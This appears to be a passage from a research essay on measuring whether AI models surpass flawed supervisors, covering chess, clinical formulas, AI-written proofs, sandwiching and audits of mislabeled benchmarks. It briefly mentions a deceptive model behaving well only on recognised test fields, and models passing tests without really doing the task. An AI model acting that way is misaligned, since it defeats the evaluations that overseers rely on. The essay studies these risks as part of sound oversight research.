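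### Beyond the hardest labeled problem

"Hard" in these experiments always means hard for some chosen group. A college physics question is beyond most third graders, but a physicist wrote it and knew the answer. Hase and colleagues say that their results may not extend to problems that people can't label reliably even with almost unlimited effort, such as unsolved scientific questions. The decline they saw between eighth-grade and third-grade examples is a reason for caution, but it can't be used to predict results on unsolved problems, because nobody knows where those problems would fall on the same scale.

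Problems with gold labels may also be unrepresentative. Exam writers choose questions with one clear answer that they can usually check. People have also published many similar questions with solutions, which gives a model far more to draw on. In *Three Concrete Challenges...*, Canavan and colleagues cover some of the ways real problems could be less convenient, but they had to guess which ones would matter.

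Gold labels can also fail to show whether a model would copy human errors. Suppose 1,000 hard problems have gold labels because specialists solved them. A model that has learned the true rule scores 100%, and so does a human simulator that predicts what specialists would say. Now suppose specialists would be wrong on 300 of the next 1,000 problems. The first model would still be right every time, while the simulator would be 70% accurate. Scores on the original problems could not have distinguished the two models because the specialists were right on those problems.

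Experiments could reveal more if researchers also asked the people they treat as supervisors to answer the hard test problems. Fifth graders' answers to eighth-grade science questions would provide the missing supervisor score and let researchers count how many of the fifth graders' errors the model corrects and how many it shares. This would still test only for fifth graders' mistakes. A model trained mostly on adult writing might avoid all of those and still repeat adults' mistakes.

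*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) proposes two approaches for tasks on which nobody can evaluate performance. Researchers could develop a theory of generalization good enough to predict performance on the hard task from training on the easy one, or they could find better ways to evaluate the hard task itself. The conflicting results from mathematics, chess and truth probes suggest that researchers are not close to having such a theory.

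## What can be learned where the world or a checker supplies the answer?

Gold labels for some hard tasks require no human judgment. A chess game has a winner even if no spectator understands the winning moves, and a program either passes its tests or fails. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) contrasts games with classification, where testers usually score models against human labels.

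A superhuman score on such a task doesn't by itself show that a model can surpass flawed supervisors, because the model may never have had any. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself. Its only feedback was the result of each game, so it had no human mistakes to copy. A result bears directly on the problem only if the model learned from human judgments and the test goes beyond what people can do, and few cases meet both conditions in full.

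| System | What it learned from | How far the test reaches |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Games against itself | Past the best human players |
| Formulas that imitate clinicians | Clinicians' judgments | Past individual clinicians, on cases that other clinicians had diagnosed |
| Chess model trained on weak players' games | Human moves | Past those players, but not past strong ones |
| Microsoft's diagnostic system | Mostly human text, through the language models it uses | Past general physicians, with no comparison to specialists |
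| Models that proved VP ≠ VNP | Human text and probably automatic checks | Past anything mathematicians had proved |

### Formulas that outperform the clinicians they imitate

An early example of a student surpassing its human supervisors comes from psychology. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients, each of whom had a diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. The psychologists saw only the patient's scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic.

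For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from a weighted sum of 11 MMPI scores. He did not use the patients' diagnoses in the fitting, so the psychologist was the supervisor and the formula was the student.

Goldberg compared the psychologists' judgments and the formulas' predictions with the diagnoses, and 25 of the 29 formulas did better than the psychologists they imitated. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. Formulas fitted to only a tenth of the patients and scored on the rest still did better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

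An equation from earlier research on judgment shows where the gain came from:

psychologist's correlation = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

formula's correlation = G × Rₑ

Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ measures how well a psychologist's own formula predicts that psychologist's ratings. G measures how closely those two formulas agree. C measures whether the psychologist picks up anything real that a weighted sum can't express.

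On average, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The formula's correlation is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Multiplying by Rₛ to account for the psychologist's inconsistency reduces this to 0.24, and insight that the formula lacks adds back about 0.05. The formula that imitated the psychologists was more accurate than they were because their inconsistency outweighed this extra insight.

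The formulas still reproduced each psychologist's mistaken ideas about which scores mattered. A simple rule that adds three MMPI scores and subtracts two others had a correlation of 0.44. If we treat that rule as the ceiling and calculate something like PGR from the correlations, the typical formula recovered (0.31 − 0.28) / (0.44 − 0.28), or about a fifth of the gap. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a formula that imitates them will also misuse it. Li and Cai's mathematics leads to the same conclusion.

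The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35, higher than the typical formula's. A formula fitted to that average did slightly worse (0.33), because averaging had already removed much of their inconsistency and the formula lost some of their insight.

One weakness of the study is that the diagnoses, which came from seven hospitals and clinics, were also human judgments, though presumably based on much more than a questionnaire. Goldberg marks three of the seven groups of patients as "uncontaminated", which in this kind of research normally means that whoever made the diagnosis had not seen the test scores. The typical formula beat the typical psychologist in two of those groups, by 0.02 and 0.10, but lost by 0.07 in the largest of the three. Weighted by the number of patients, the formulas were 0.02 behind in the uncontaminated groups and 0.04 ahead in the other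 four. The evidence that the students surpassed their supervisors is therefore weaker in the uncontaminated groups, whose gold labels are the most independent.

### A chess model trained on weaker players

Game results don't have this problem, because the rules of chess determine whether a position is checkmate. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three language-model-style networks on games from Lichess, an online chess site. Each network's training games came only from players rated up to a set limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks learned to predict the next move from the moves so far, without being given the rules or the players' ratings.

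Each network then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, and the researchers calculated the network's rating from the results. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The gain depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the network chooses each move as often as it estimates the players would. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a network playing this way can never beat the best player in the data, because its expected score is the average of the players' scores. Near a temperature of 0, the network always plays the move it gives the highest probability. This amounts to a vote among all the players it learned from, in which the most popular move wins.

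Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% split evenly among six blunders, with 10% choosing each. A network that always plays the most common move would then play the best move every time. But if we scored it against the moves of randomly chosen players, it would match them only 40% of the time.

Now suppose that all 60% make the same tempting blunder. The vote chooses the blunder every time, so the network does worse in this position than the players did. Voting removes scattered errors but amplifies an error that most voters share.

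Averages of numerical judgments behave similarly, though they preserve shared errors instead of amplifying them. If k judges have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation ρ between any two of them, the variance of the average error is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

Adding judges reduces the variance from their independent errors but not from the errors they share. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 29 judges leaves 52% of a single judge's error variance, and averaging an unlimited number would still leave 50%.

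The results of the chess experiment fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature to near zero raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but it rose much more in a few positions, possibly those where individual players blundered in different ways.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of players' moves in positions that came up often enough to compare. Diversity fell as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. Stronger players' remaining errors may come from things they have all failed to understand. This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not change diversity while holding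 skill constant.

These results are more encouraging than those on the chess puzzles in Burns and colleagues' study, where large students recovered little of the gap, but those students learned from one small model instead of a crowd of people. Zhang and colleagues' network learned entirely from flawed human play and surpassed it, but a rating of 1500 is well within human ability. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert.

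### Established diagnoses and missing outcomes

Problems in medicine are harder, and solving them has more practical value. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. On difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while general physicians who could consult reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

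The answer key did not come from the physicians in the comparison, so the system lost no marks for disagreeing with them. But somebody had already reached the diagnosis in each published case. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that specialists or teams usually handle cases this complex, and the study left specialists out. The system did much better than generalists, but the study does not show that it can diagnose cases that no doctor can.

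It also does not show a student correcting its supervisors. According to IT之家, much of the improvement came from the underlying language models, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results. These models learned from a vast range of human writing, including medical writing, not from the judgments of the generalists they outperformed. Their training data may also have included discussions of some of the published cases.

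An established diagnosis is still an expert's conclusion. Outcomes, such as whether a patient later has a heart attack, would depend less on expert judgment. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients, and that Microsoft plans a study in a hospital.

Even accurate outcomes can introduce the supervisor's errors into an evaluation if the supervisor decides which outcomes get recorded. Suppose doctors see 1,000 patients and order a flawless test for the 300 they suspect of having a disease. Of the 700 untested patients, 35 also have the disease, but their records don't show it. A model that identifies 30 of those 35 has corrected the doctors 30 times. The evaluation will count these corrections as false alarms if it treats untested patients as healthy, and will leave them out if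 it excludes those patients.

Neither approach gives the model credit for noticing what the doctors missed, even though every recorded test result is correct. Fixing this requires finding out what happened to at least some of the patients the doctors did not suspect. Goldberg's data had a related limitation because it included only patients whose diagnosis was clearly psychosis or clearly neurosis, so it couldn't show how the formulas would do on borderline cases.

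### Forecasts that events settle

Forecasting comes closer to meeting both conditions. Language models learn much of what they know from human writing, including its mistaken expectations, but later events supply the answers. If those events haven't happened when the model answers, it can't have read the answers in training. People can forecast the same events, which provides the human score that many other tests lack.

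The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

A single outcome is weak evidence of which forecaster was right. Suppose each event in a test has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and one who always says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, where lower is better. The difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the test would need nearly 340 independent questions for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Questions about the same election or war tend to have correlated outcomes, so a real test would need more.

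Combining forecasts can help, as it did in chess. Goldberg describes a 1967 study by Winkler in which people predicted the winning margins of football games over a season. The combined forecast always did better than the average individual. But combining helps less when forecasters make the same mistakes. The errors of the three language models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* had a correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, averaging their forecasts would remove only about 15% of the error variance.

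Forecasting tests also favor questions that events can settle quickly and clearly. A model could predict next month's inflation well but the effects of a policy over 30 years poorly. Some questions never get an answer, such as what would have happened if a government had chosen differently.

### Proofs beyond what mathematicians had found

Mathematics now most clearly shows that a test can measure ability beyond the human level without human labels. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs by their models that VP ≠ VNP, as Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979.

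The conjecture is about the determinant and the permanent, two similar quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, the determinant adds some products of the entries and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. Computers can calculate the determinant of an n-by-n table in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n. Valiant conjectured that no method using only addition and multiplication can do this for the permanent.

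Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two results. Leaving out constant factors in the exponents, these are the minimum numbers of operations that the models proved necessary:

Anthropic: exp((log n)^(4/3))

OpenAI: exp((log n)^(5/4))

Any fixed power of n equals exp(c × log n) for some constant c. Since (log n)^(4/3) and (log n)^(5/4) both eventually exceed c × log n, no fixed power of n is enough.

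Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Anthropic's version has about 73,000 lines, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). Lean can check a proof without an answer key or a mathematician who already knows the proof. This problem could not have been on a test that mathematicians wrote from results they could prove themselves.

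A checker can even confirm a proof before anyone understands it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 results that OpenAI released in October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to hard puzzles. That proof had a Lean certificate, although apparently no one had understood it at the time. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls a later set of AI-written manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that researchers still need to turn into understanding.

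That later release included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Anthropic's models also disproved. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers had relied on it for 27 years. If they had labeled a true-or-false test, they would probably have marked "false" as wrong. The models were trained on many papers that assumed the hypothesis, so they seem to have corrected an error that many experts shared.

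Measuring a model's true accuracy requires a fixed list of problems and a count of failures as well as successes, so a few spectacular proofs aren't enough. Suppose a company tries 10,000 open problems and publishes the 100 that its model solves. Every published proof could be correct even though the model solved only 1% of the problems it attempted. A failed attempt is also ambiguous, since the conjecture may be false or the proof too hard to find. To measure performance, developers could publish the list of problems before their models start work.

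### What did these models learn from?

The proofs meet the condition that a test should go beyond human ability, but it is much less clear whether the models reached that level by generalizing from human judgments.

Anthropic describes the Claude model that wrote a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem as a general-purpose internal research model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the October results to "an internal frontier model". Neither description reveals how much of the training relied on automatic checks. A general-purpose model could still have been trained extensively on problems that a computer can grade. DeepSeek, for instance, reports that it rewarded its R1 model for correct final answers in mathematics and for code that passed tests. The leading American companies have very likely used similar methods.

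If a proof checker or an answer key supplied the rewards, the supervisor for mathematics made almost no mistakes. The model would then resemble the gold-trained copy in a weak-to-strong experiment, and we could learn little from its success about a student whose supervisor does make mistakes. Human writing also contributed, since the models learned mathematical language and methods from it. Developers could estimate how much the rewards and the writing each contributed by withholding the automatic rewards from one version of the model and scoring both versions with Lean.

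The checker can also help after training ends, because agents with access to Lean can try a step, see it rejected and try again. In Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, a team of agents worked for just under two weeks and produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write. The plan closely followed Andrew Wiles's original proof, so in this case people could already do the mathematics. A model judging whether an economic policy is wise has no comparable checker to reject its bad ideas, so success with Lean may overstate how well it would do.

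### What automatic tests can miss

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but someone has to check that this is the statement people care about. When developers at the cryptography company Succinct formalized a paper with Claude's help, most of the human labor went into writing and reviewing statements and definitions, according to *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. A mathematical theorem may take only a few lines to state, but a cryptographic protocol can require people to review a thousand lines.

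Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. That works when a trusted formal statement already exists, which was not the case for the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. For Anthropic's proof, AI models compared the Lean version with the printed one. This comparison could miss a misunderstanding that those models share with the model that wrote the proof.

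Program tests leave larger gaps because they usually cover only some of the possible inputs. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 randomly chosen tests (0.99^100). The risk is greater if the model trained on the same kind of tests, since it may have learned to pass them without doing the task properly. Whoever wrote the tests may also have overlooked the same unusual case as the people who wrote the training examples, and then even running the tests perfectly won't reveal the error.

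Laboratory experiments can settle whether a molecule binds to a protein, but each answer takes time and money, so researchers tend to test the candidates they already find promising. As with the patients whom doctors never tested, a model's best unconventional suggestions may go unscored.

The largest uncertainty is whether success on any of these tasks carries over to tasks whose answers can't be checked this way. Developers can train models on whatever they can check, so models may be strongest on the tasks that are easiest to test.

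The recent proofs allow a more informative experiment. Researchers could collect statements that experts had judged wrongly and that Lean has since settled. They could train a model only on mathematicians' judgments about easier statements, with no automatic rewards, and then ask it which of the collected statements are true. The model's pretraining text would have to predate the proofs, and the test would also have to include statements that the experts had judged correctly, so that a model couldn't succeed just by contradicting them. The model would then have learned from fallible people and been tested on questions that included ones those people got wrong.

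## Can held-out experts stand in for the truth?

Many hard tasks have no proof checker or later event to settle the answer. Held-out experts can label the test problems instead, so that a model loses marks for copying the supervisor's mistakes. The more often the experts are wrong, the less a score against their answers can prove.

Let s be the model's agreement with the expert labels and e the experts' error rate. As with the supervisor's labels, the model's true accuracy is at least s − e. The supervisor got 80% of the hard problems right. If the experts get 95% right, any model that agrees with them on more than 85% of the problems must be more accurate than the supervisor. Model A, which is 91% accurate, would agree with the experts on at least 86% and pass. Model B, which is 77% accurate, could agree with them on at most 82% and would fail.

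But no score against the experts' labels can prove that a model is more accurate than the experts, just as no score against the supervisor's labels could prove that it had surpassed the supervisor. The method also weakens quickly as the experts get worse. If they were wrong on 18% of the problems, a model would need a score above 98% to prove that it had beaten a supervisor with 80% accuracy.

### Sandwiching

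In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment, now called sandwiching, in which a model is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts understand the task but can't do it reliably. They may question, prompt or train the model however they like, but without help from experts or anything experts have written. When they are convinced the model performs well, the experts score the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or the medical literature.

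*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first such experiment, in a simplified form. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant but couldn't train it, and published answer keys replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from MMLU. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read the whole story.

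| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One participant alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four participants voting | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model with a plain prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One participant with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four participants with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone. They learned to trust its facts more than its long chains of reasoning, and they often restarted the conversation to see whether it would give the same answer. But when the vote of assisted participants reached the highest possible confidence on an MMLU question, it was right only 81% of the time. They could not have discovered this overconfidence without the answer key.

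The experiment was small. Each task had 100 questions per condition and five participants, one of whom the researchers excluded because they performed too well. (The person excluded from the MMLU results scored 84% without the model.) Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a supervisor working beyond human knowledge would never get, though the researchers found little sign that this improved their accuracy.

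MMLU no longer works for this purpose with the best models. The 90% for experts was a guess about how a committee of them would do, and leading models now exceed it, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). A sandwiching experiment with a current model needs a task on which experts are still clearly ahead.

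Ansh, in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, suggests looking for test tasks in fields that resemble the ones that matter but are easier to evaluate. For example, designing secure cryptographic protocols may be about as hard as AI safety research, and easier to judge only because people have worked on it for longer. Developers could then run the experiment on the model they plan to deploy. Ansh warns that a model trying to deceive its developers might recognize the test field and behave well only there.

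### Whose score must the model beat?

To show that a model has surpassed its supervisor, developers also need the supervisor's own score, which is easy to underestimate. On MMLU, the model's best result was more than 8 points above the score of a typical unaided participant, but slightly below the score of four unaided participants voting together. The model therefore counts as better than the unaided participants only if we compare it with a typical individual rather than with the group vote.

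*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) found that earlier claims of superhuman performance often relied on weak human scores. The best systems beat people on 6 of the 10 tasks in SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. But on most of these tasks people had answered only 100 questions, as little as 3% of the test, while the systems answered all of them. Workers on one task earned an average of $3.60 an hour. The human score was a majority vote on most tasks and an average of individual scores on another. For SQuAD 1.1, a reading test, researchers scored one worker's answers against other workers' answers, so the "human performance" measured agreement among workers.

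Some of the answer keys were also wrong in ways no person could anticipate. A question about what changes an object's motion had "Mass of the object" marked true and "The object's mass" marked false. A model trained on thousands of labels from the same source can learn accidental patterns in them, and can then beat people at predicting the key without understanding the text any better. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence at the time that models understood language better than people, or that people were still ahead.

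They recommend training and paying people properly, and publishing each person's answers so that others can recalculate the score. In a test of whether a model has surpassed its supervisor, those people should be the supervisors themselves or others like them.

### How experts made GPQA's answer key

GPQA, a test that Rein and colleagues designed to be hard even for people with a search engine, measures both groups in the sandwich. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each. Other experts in the same field, who held or were pursuing PhDs, then answered them. So did skilled people from outside the field, who had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes on average. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the non-experts scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while the experts scored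 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified in retrospect.

The 65% measures how often the expert who answered a question agreed with the expert who wrote it. When they disagree, either could be wrong. If each were right on more than 82.5% of the questions, they would both be right, and therefore agree, on more than 65%. So at least one of them must be right on 82.5% or fewer. That is probably the expert answering, since the writer chose the topic and had already worked out a solution, but we can't determine this from the agreement score alone.

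Many developers use only GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Requiring two experts to confirm the answer key removes wrong keys very effectively if the experts' mistakes are independent. Suppose 10% of the original keys are wrong, and an expert gives the same answer as the key 70% of the time when the key is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. Two experts would both confirm 49% of the right keys and 1% of the wrong ones, so only about 0.2% of the remaining questions would have a wrong key. If the wrong keys instead reflect a misconception common in the field, each expert might confirm them half the time. Both would then confirm a quarter of them, and more than 5% of the remaining questions would have a wrong key.

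This selection also biases the human scores. The two experts got every Diamond question right because the designers kept only the questions both had answered correctly, so a fair comparison would need new experts. Requiring most non-experts to fail could also bring back some questions with wrong keys, because a wrong key causes correct answers to be marked wrong.

### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

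Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) relied even more heavily on failure to select its questions, but used failure by models. Its 2,500 public questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. Each question first went to several leading models, and human reviewers saw it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and the reviewers chose from those. A $500,000 prize pool rewarded the best questions.

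Sending reviewers only the questions that models fail can concentrate mistakes in the answer key. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 have a wrong key. The models are marked wrong on all 50, because a correct answer doesn't match the key, and on 150 of the other 950. Reviewers then receive 200 questions, of which 25% have a wrong key, compared with 5% of the original submissions.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which two other groups have relabeled. By the more thorough relabeling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Guo ran 66 image classifiers and kept the 1,892 photographs that all of them got wrong, judged by the original labels. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% were mislabeled. The filter kept about a fifth of all the mislabeled photographs, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labeled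 ones. Only 11% of the photographs it kept were correctly labeled pictures of a single object, the kind of hard example a test designer would hope to find.

Careful review after filtering may remove the extra wrong labels that the filter leaves in a test. ImageNet-A is a test made of photographs that a classifier had failed. After the filter had run, people picked out clear pictures of single objects. In Guo's audit, about 10% of the test's labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. In ImageNet-Hard, which used a stricter filter, 32% of the photographs taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Correcting these changed the best model's score by only about 1 point and moved the top ten models by at most two places.

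### What auditors found in the hardest exams

HLE's reviewers didn't have to verify a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. In 2025, FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI research tools, had experts check the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions with help from its own software. It estimated that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers. HLE's team then ran its own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

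In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution separately, several models attempted the question eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions as written. For questions that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections before the final decision, which yielded 1,143 repaired questions. They classed the remaining 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the worked solution, so not all 1,143 repaired questions had wrong answers.

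Every model scored higher on the revised exam, by about 8 to 12 points, and the order of the seven models in the results stayed the same, apart from breaking one tie. The order did change on the subset of questions whose wording or answer the experts had revised:

| Model | Original questions in this subset | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% |
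| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% |

GPT-5.2 rose from third to first. A ranking can therefore look stable overall even when the models rank differently on the flawed questions alone.

Faculty and graduate researchers found even more problems when they audited six physics tests for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They sorted apparent failures into real mistakes by the model, mistakes by the automatic grader, and flaws in the question or its answer.

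| Test | Questions audited | Flawed questions | GPT-5.6 Sol before | GPT-5.6 Sol after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE physics questions | 98 failures, from 202 | 86 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 56 failures, from 100 | 13 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 failures, from 100 | 26 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 22 failures, from 100 | 18 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 30 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
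| CritPt | 56 of 70, whatever the model answered | 21 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

Only 8 of the 98 HLE failures were the model's own errors. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, grading errors often caused the failures. In one case, the grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. Many of the flawed questions omitted information needed for a unique answer. For instance, a CritPt question asked for an energy without specifying which of two conventions to use, and their results differ by a factor of four.

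The before and after scores are not strictly comparable, since the experts removed or rewrote many questions. CritPt's official solutions were also unavailable, so the auditors derived their own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the audited CritPt questions before anyone repaired them, so most of the CritPt increase came from the change in grading.

### Rechecking only the failures

On the first four tests, the auditors looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. That saves experts' time, but they will never see a question on which the model and the key share an error. If they correct the key wherever the model was right, the new score is:

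agreement score + rate of corrections = true accuracy + rate of shared errors

Auditing only disagreements misses the errors a model shares with its supervisor, so the resulting score is too high by the rate of those shared errors. Model A's score would rise from 81% against the supervisor's labels to 96% after the audit, because 150 of its 190 apparent errors are corrections of the supervisor. Model B's would rise from 95% to 96%. The two models would look equally good, although Model A is 91% accurate and Model B is 77% accurate. Auditing disagreements can still be useful in a design that also samples agreements.

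Such an audit can also favor the model whose failures the experts check. Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6 Sol on PHYBench and UGPhysics before the physics audit and trailed it on both afterwards. Better grading explains some of the change. But the auditors had removed only flawed questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed, so Gemini would have lost credit for any of those on which it had matched the answer key. CMT-Benchmark and CritPt avoid this problem because the selection of questions didn't depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. The order on CritPt stayed the same. On CMT-Benchmark, the open model Kimi K3 fell from a half-point lead to third place.

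*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, used a better sample. It checked 445 questions on which four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models missed, and a random 60 of those that all twelve got right. The auditor didn't know which group a question came from or what the models had answered, and it chose its own answer before judging the answer key. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, rejected 11 of the auditor's 136 objections. Removing the 125 questions with upheld objections raised every model's score by 2 to 3 points and left the models' ranking almost unchanged.

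But the auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, not a doctor. It upheld an objection to the key on 59 of the 94 missed questions where at least eight models gave the same answer. The key may have been wrong there, or the auditor may have made the same mistake as the other models. The researchers released the flagged questions for doctors to review.

Expert labels can also become less useful after publication. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used patterns in many models' results to find probable labeling errors in published tests. One leading reward model matched the apparently wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land considers this consistent with test data leaking into training or developers tuning the model too closely to the test. Either way, the model scores higher by reproducing the experts' mistakes, which keeping their labels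 out of training should prevent.

### When does a panel help?

Test designers often ask several experts and take the majority answer. On two-answer problems, if three experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Now suppose all the experts share a misconception that makes them wrong on the same 10% of the problems, and their other errors are independent. Each is still right 80% of the time, but the majority of three is right only 86.9% of the time, and no panel of such experts, however large, can exceed 90%. Experts who learned from the same textbooks may well share such misconceptions.

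As in the chess example, voting lowers accuracy on any problem that most of the voters get wrong. If three experts each independently have a 40% chance of being right, their majority has a 35.2% chance. Resnick and colleagues prove that a panel can reverse an order that a single rater gets right, and this is how it can happen.

Suppose two models differ on only 50 questions, all of which X gets right and Y gets wrong. Every rater knows the answer to 10 of them, and each rater has a 40% chance of being right on each of the other 40. Scored against one rater, X has an expected score of 10 + 16 = 26 and Y has 24, so the better model wins. Scored against the majority of three raters, X's expected score is about 24 and Y's is about 26. The panel is more consistent than a single rater, but it is wrong more often on the 40 tricky questions, about 65% of the time instead of 60%.

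When there is no single right answer, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a classifier against each rater separately and averaging the scores. They also define a classifier's rater equivalence as the smallest number of people whose combined judgment does better than the classifier. But this method scores both the classifier and the group against other people's labels, so it can't reveal an error that everyone shares.

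Experts can also discuss their disagreements or refer them to another expert, a process called adjudication. If only one of three radiologists notices a faint shadow on a scan, a vote may overrule that person, but a discussion lets the other two look again. Adjudication can't correct a mistake that all three make, because they have no disagreement to discuss. A confident colleague may also talk the others out of a correct answer.

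The rule for settling disagreements also affects an audit's error count. In the review by HLE's creators, the disagreement rate on the health questions was 18% under their own procedure and 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Using 18% or 25% as e would give quite different lower bounds on a model's accuracy.

### Problems that are hard for the experts too

HLE-Verified's experts could not judge the 689 questions marked uncertain. They could not reach a verdict on the answer for roughly two-thirds of the physics questions that failed the first check. A model that solved the uncertain questions would get no credit for them on a test restricted to verified ones.

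Experts can sometimes judge answers to problems they couldn't solve themselves. In many cases in the physics audit, the official answer was wrong and the model's solution was correct, which the auditors could confirm once they examined the problem. Scoring a model against corrected expert labels can therefore measure ability somewhat beyond what experts show on their first attempt. But a good argument for a wrong answer can also persuade experts, as happened to some of Bowman and colleagues' participants, who accepted false claims because the model sounded confident. Experts could reduce this risk by writing down their own answer before they see the model's.

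Suppose experts label 1,000 problems and get 950 right. Against those labels, a model that has learned the true rule scores 95%, and a model that has learned to predict the experts scores 100%. The experts then review the disputed problems and correct 30 of their 50 mistakes. The first model now scores 98% and the second 97%, so the better model ranks first. If the experts had corrected only 20, the first model would score 97% and the second 98%. Expert review ranks these models correctly only if the experts recognize more than half of their own mistakes, and they are least likely to recognize a mistake when they can't follow the argument for the correct answer.

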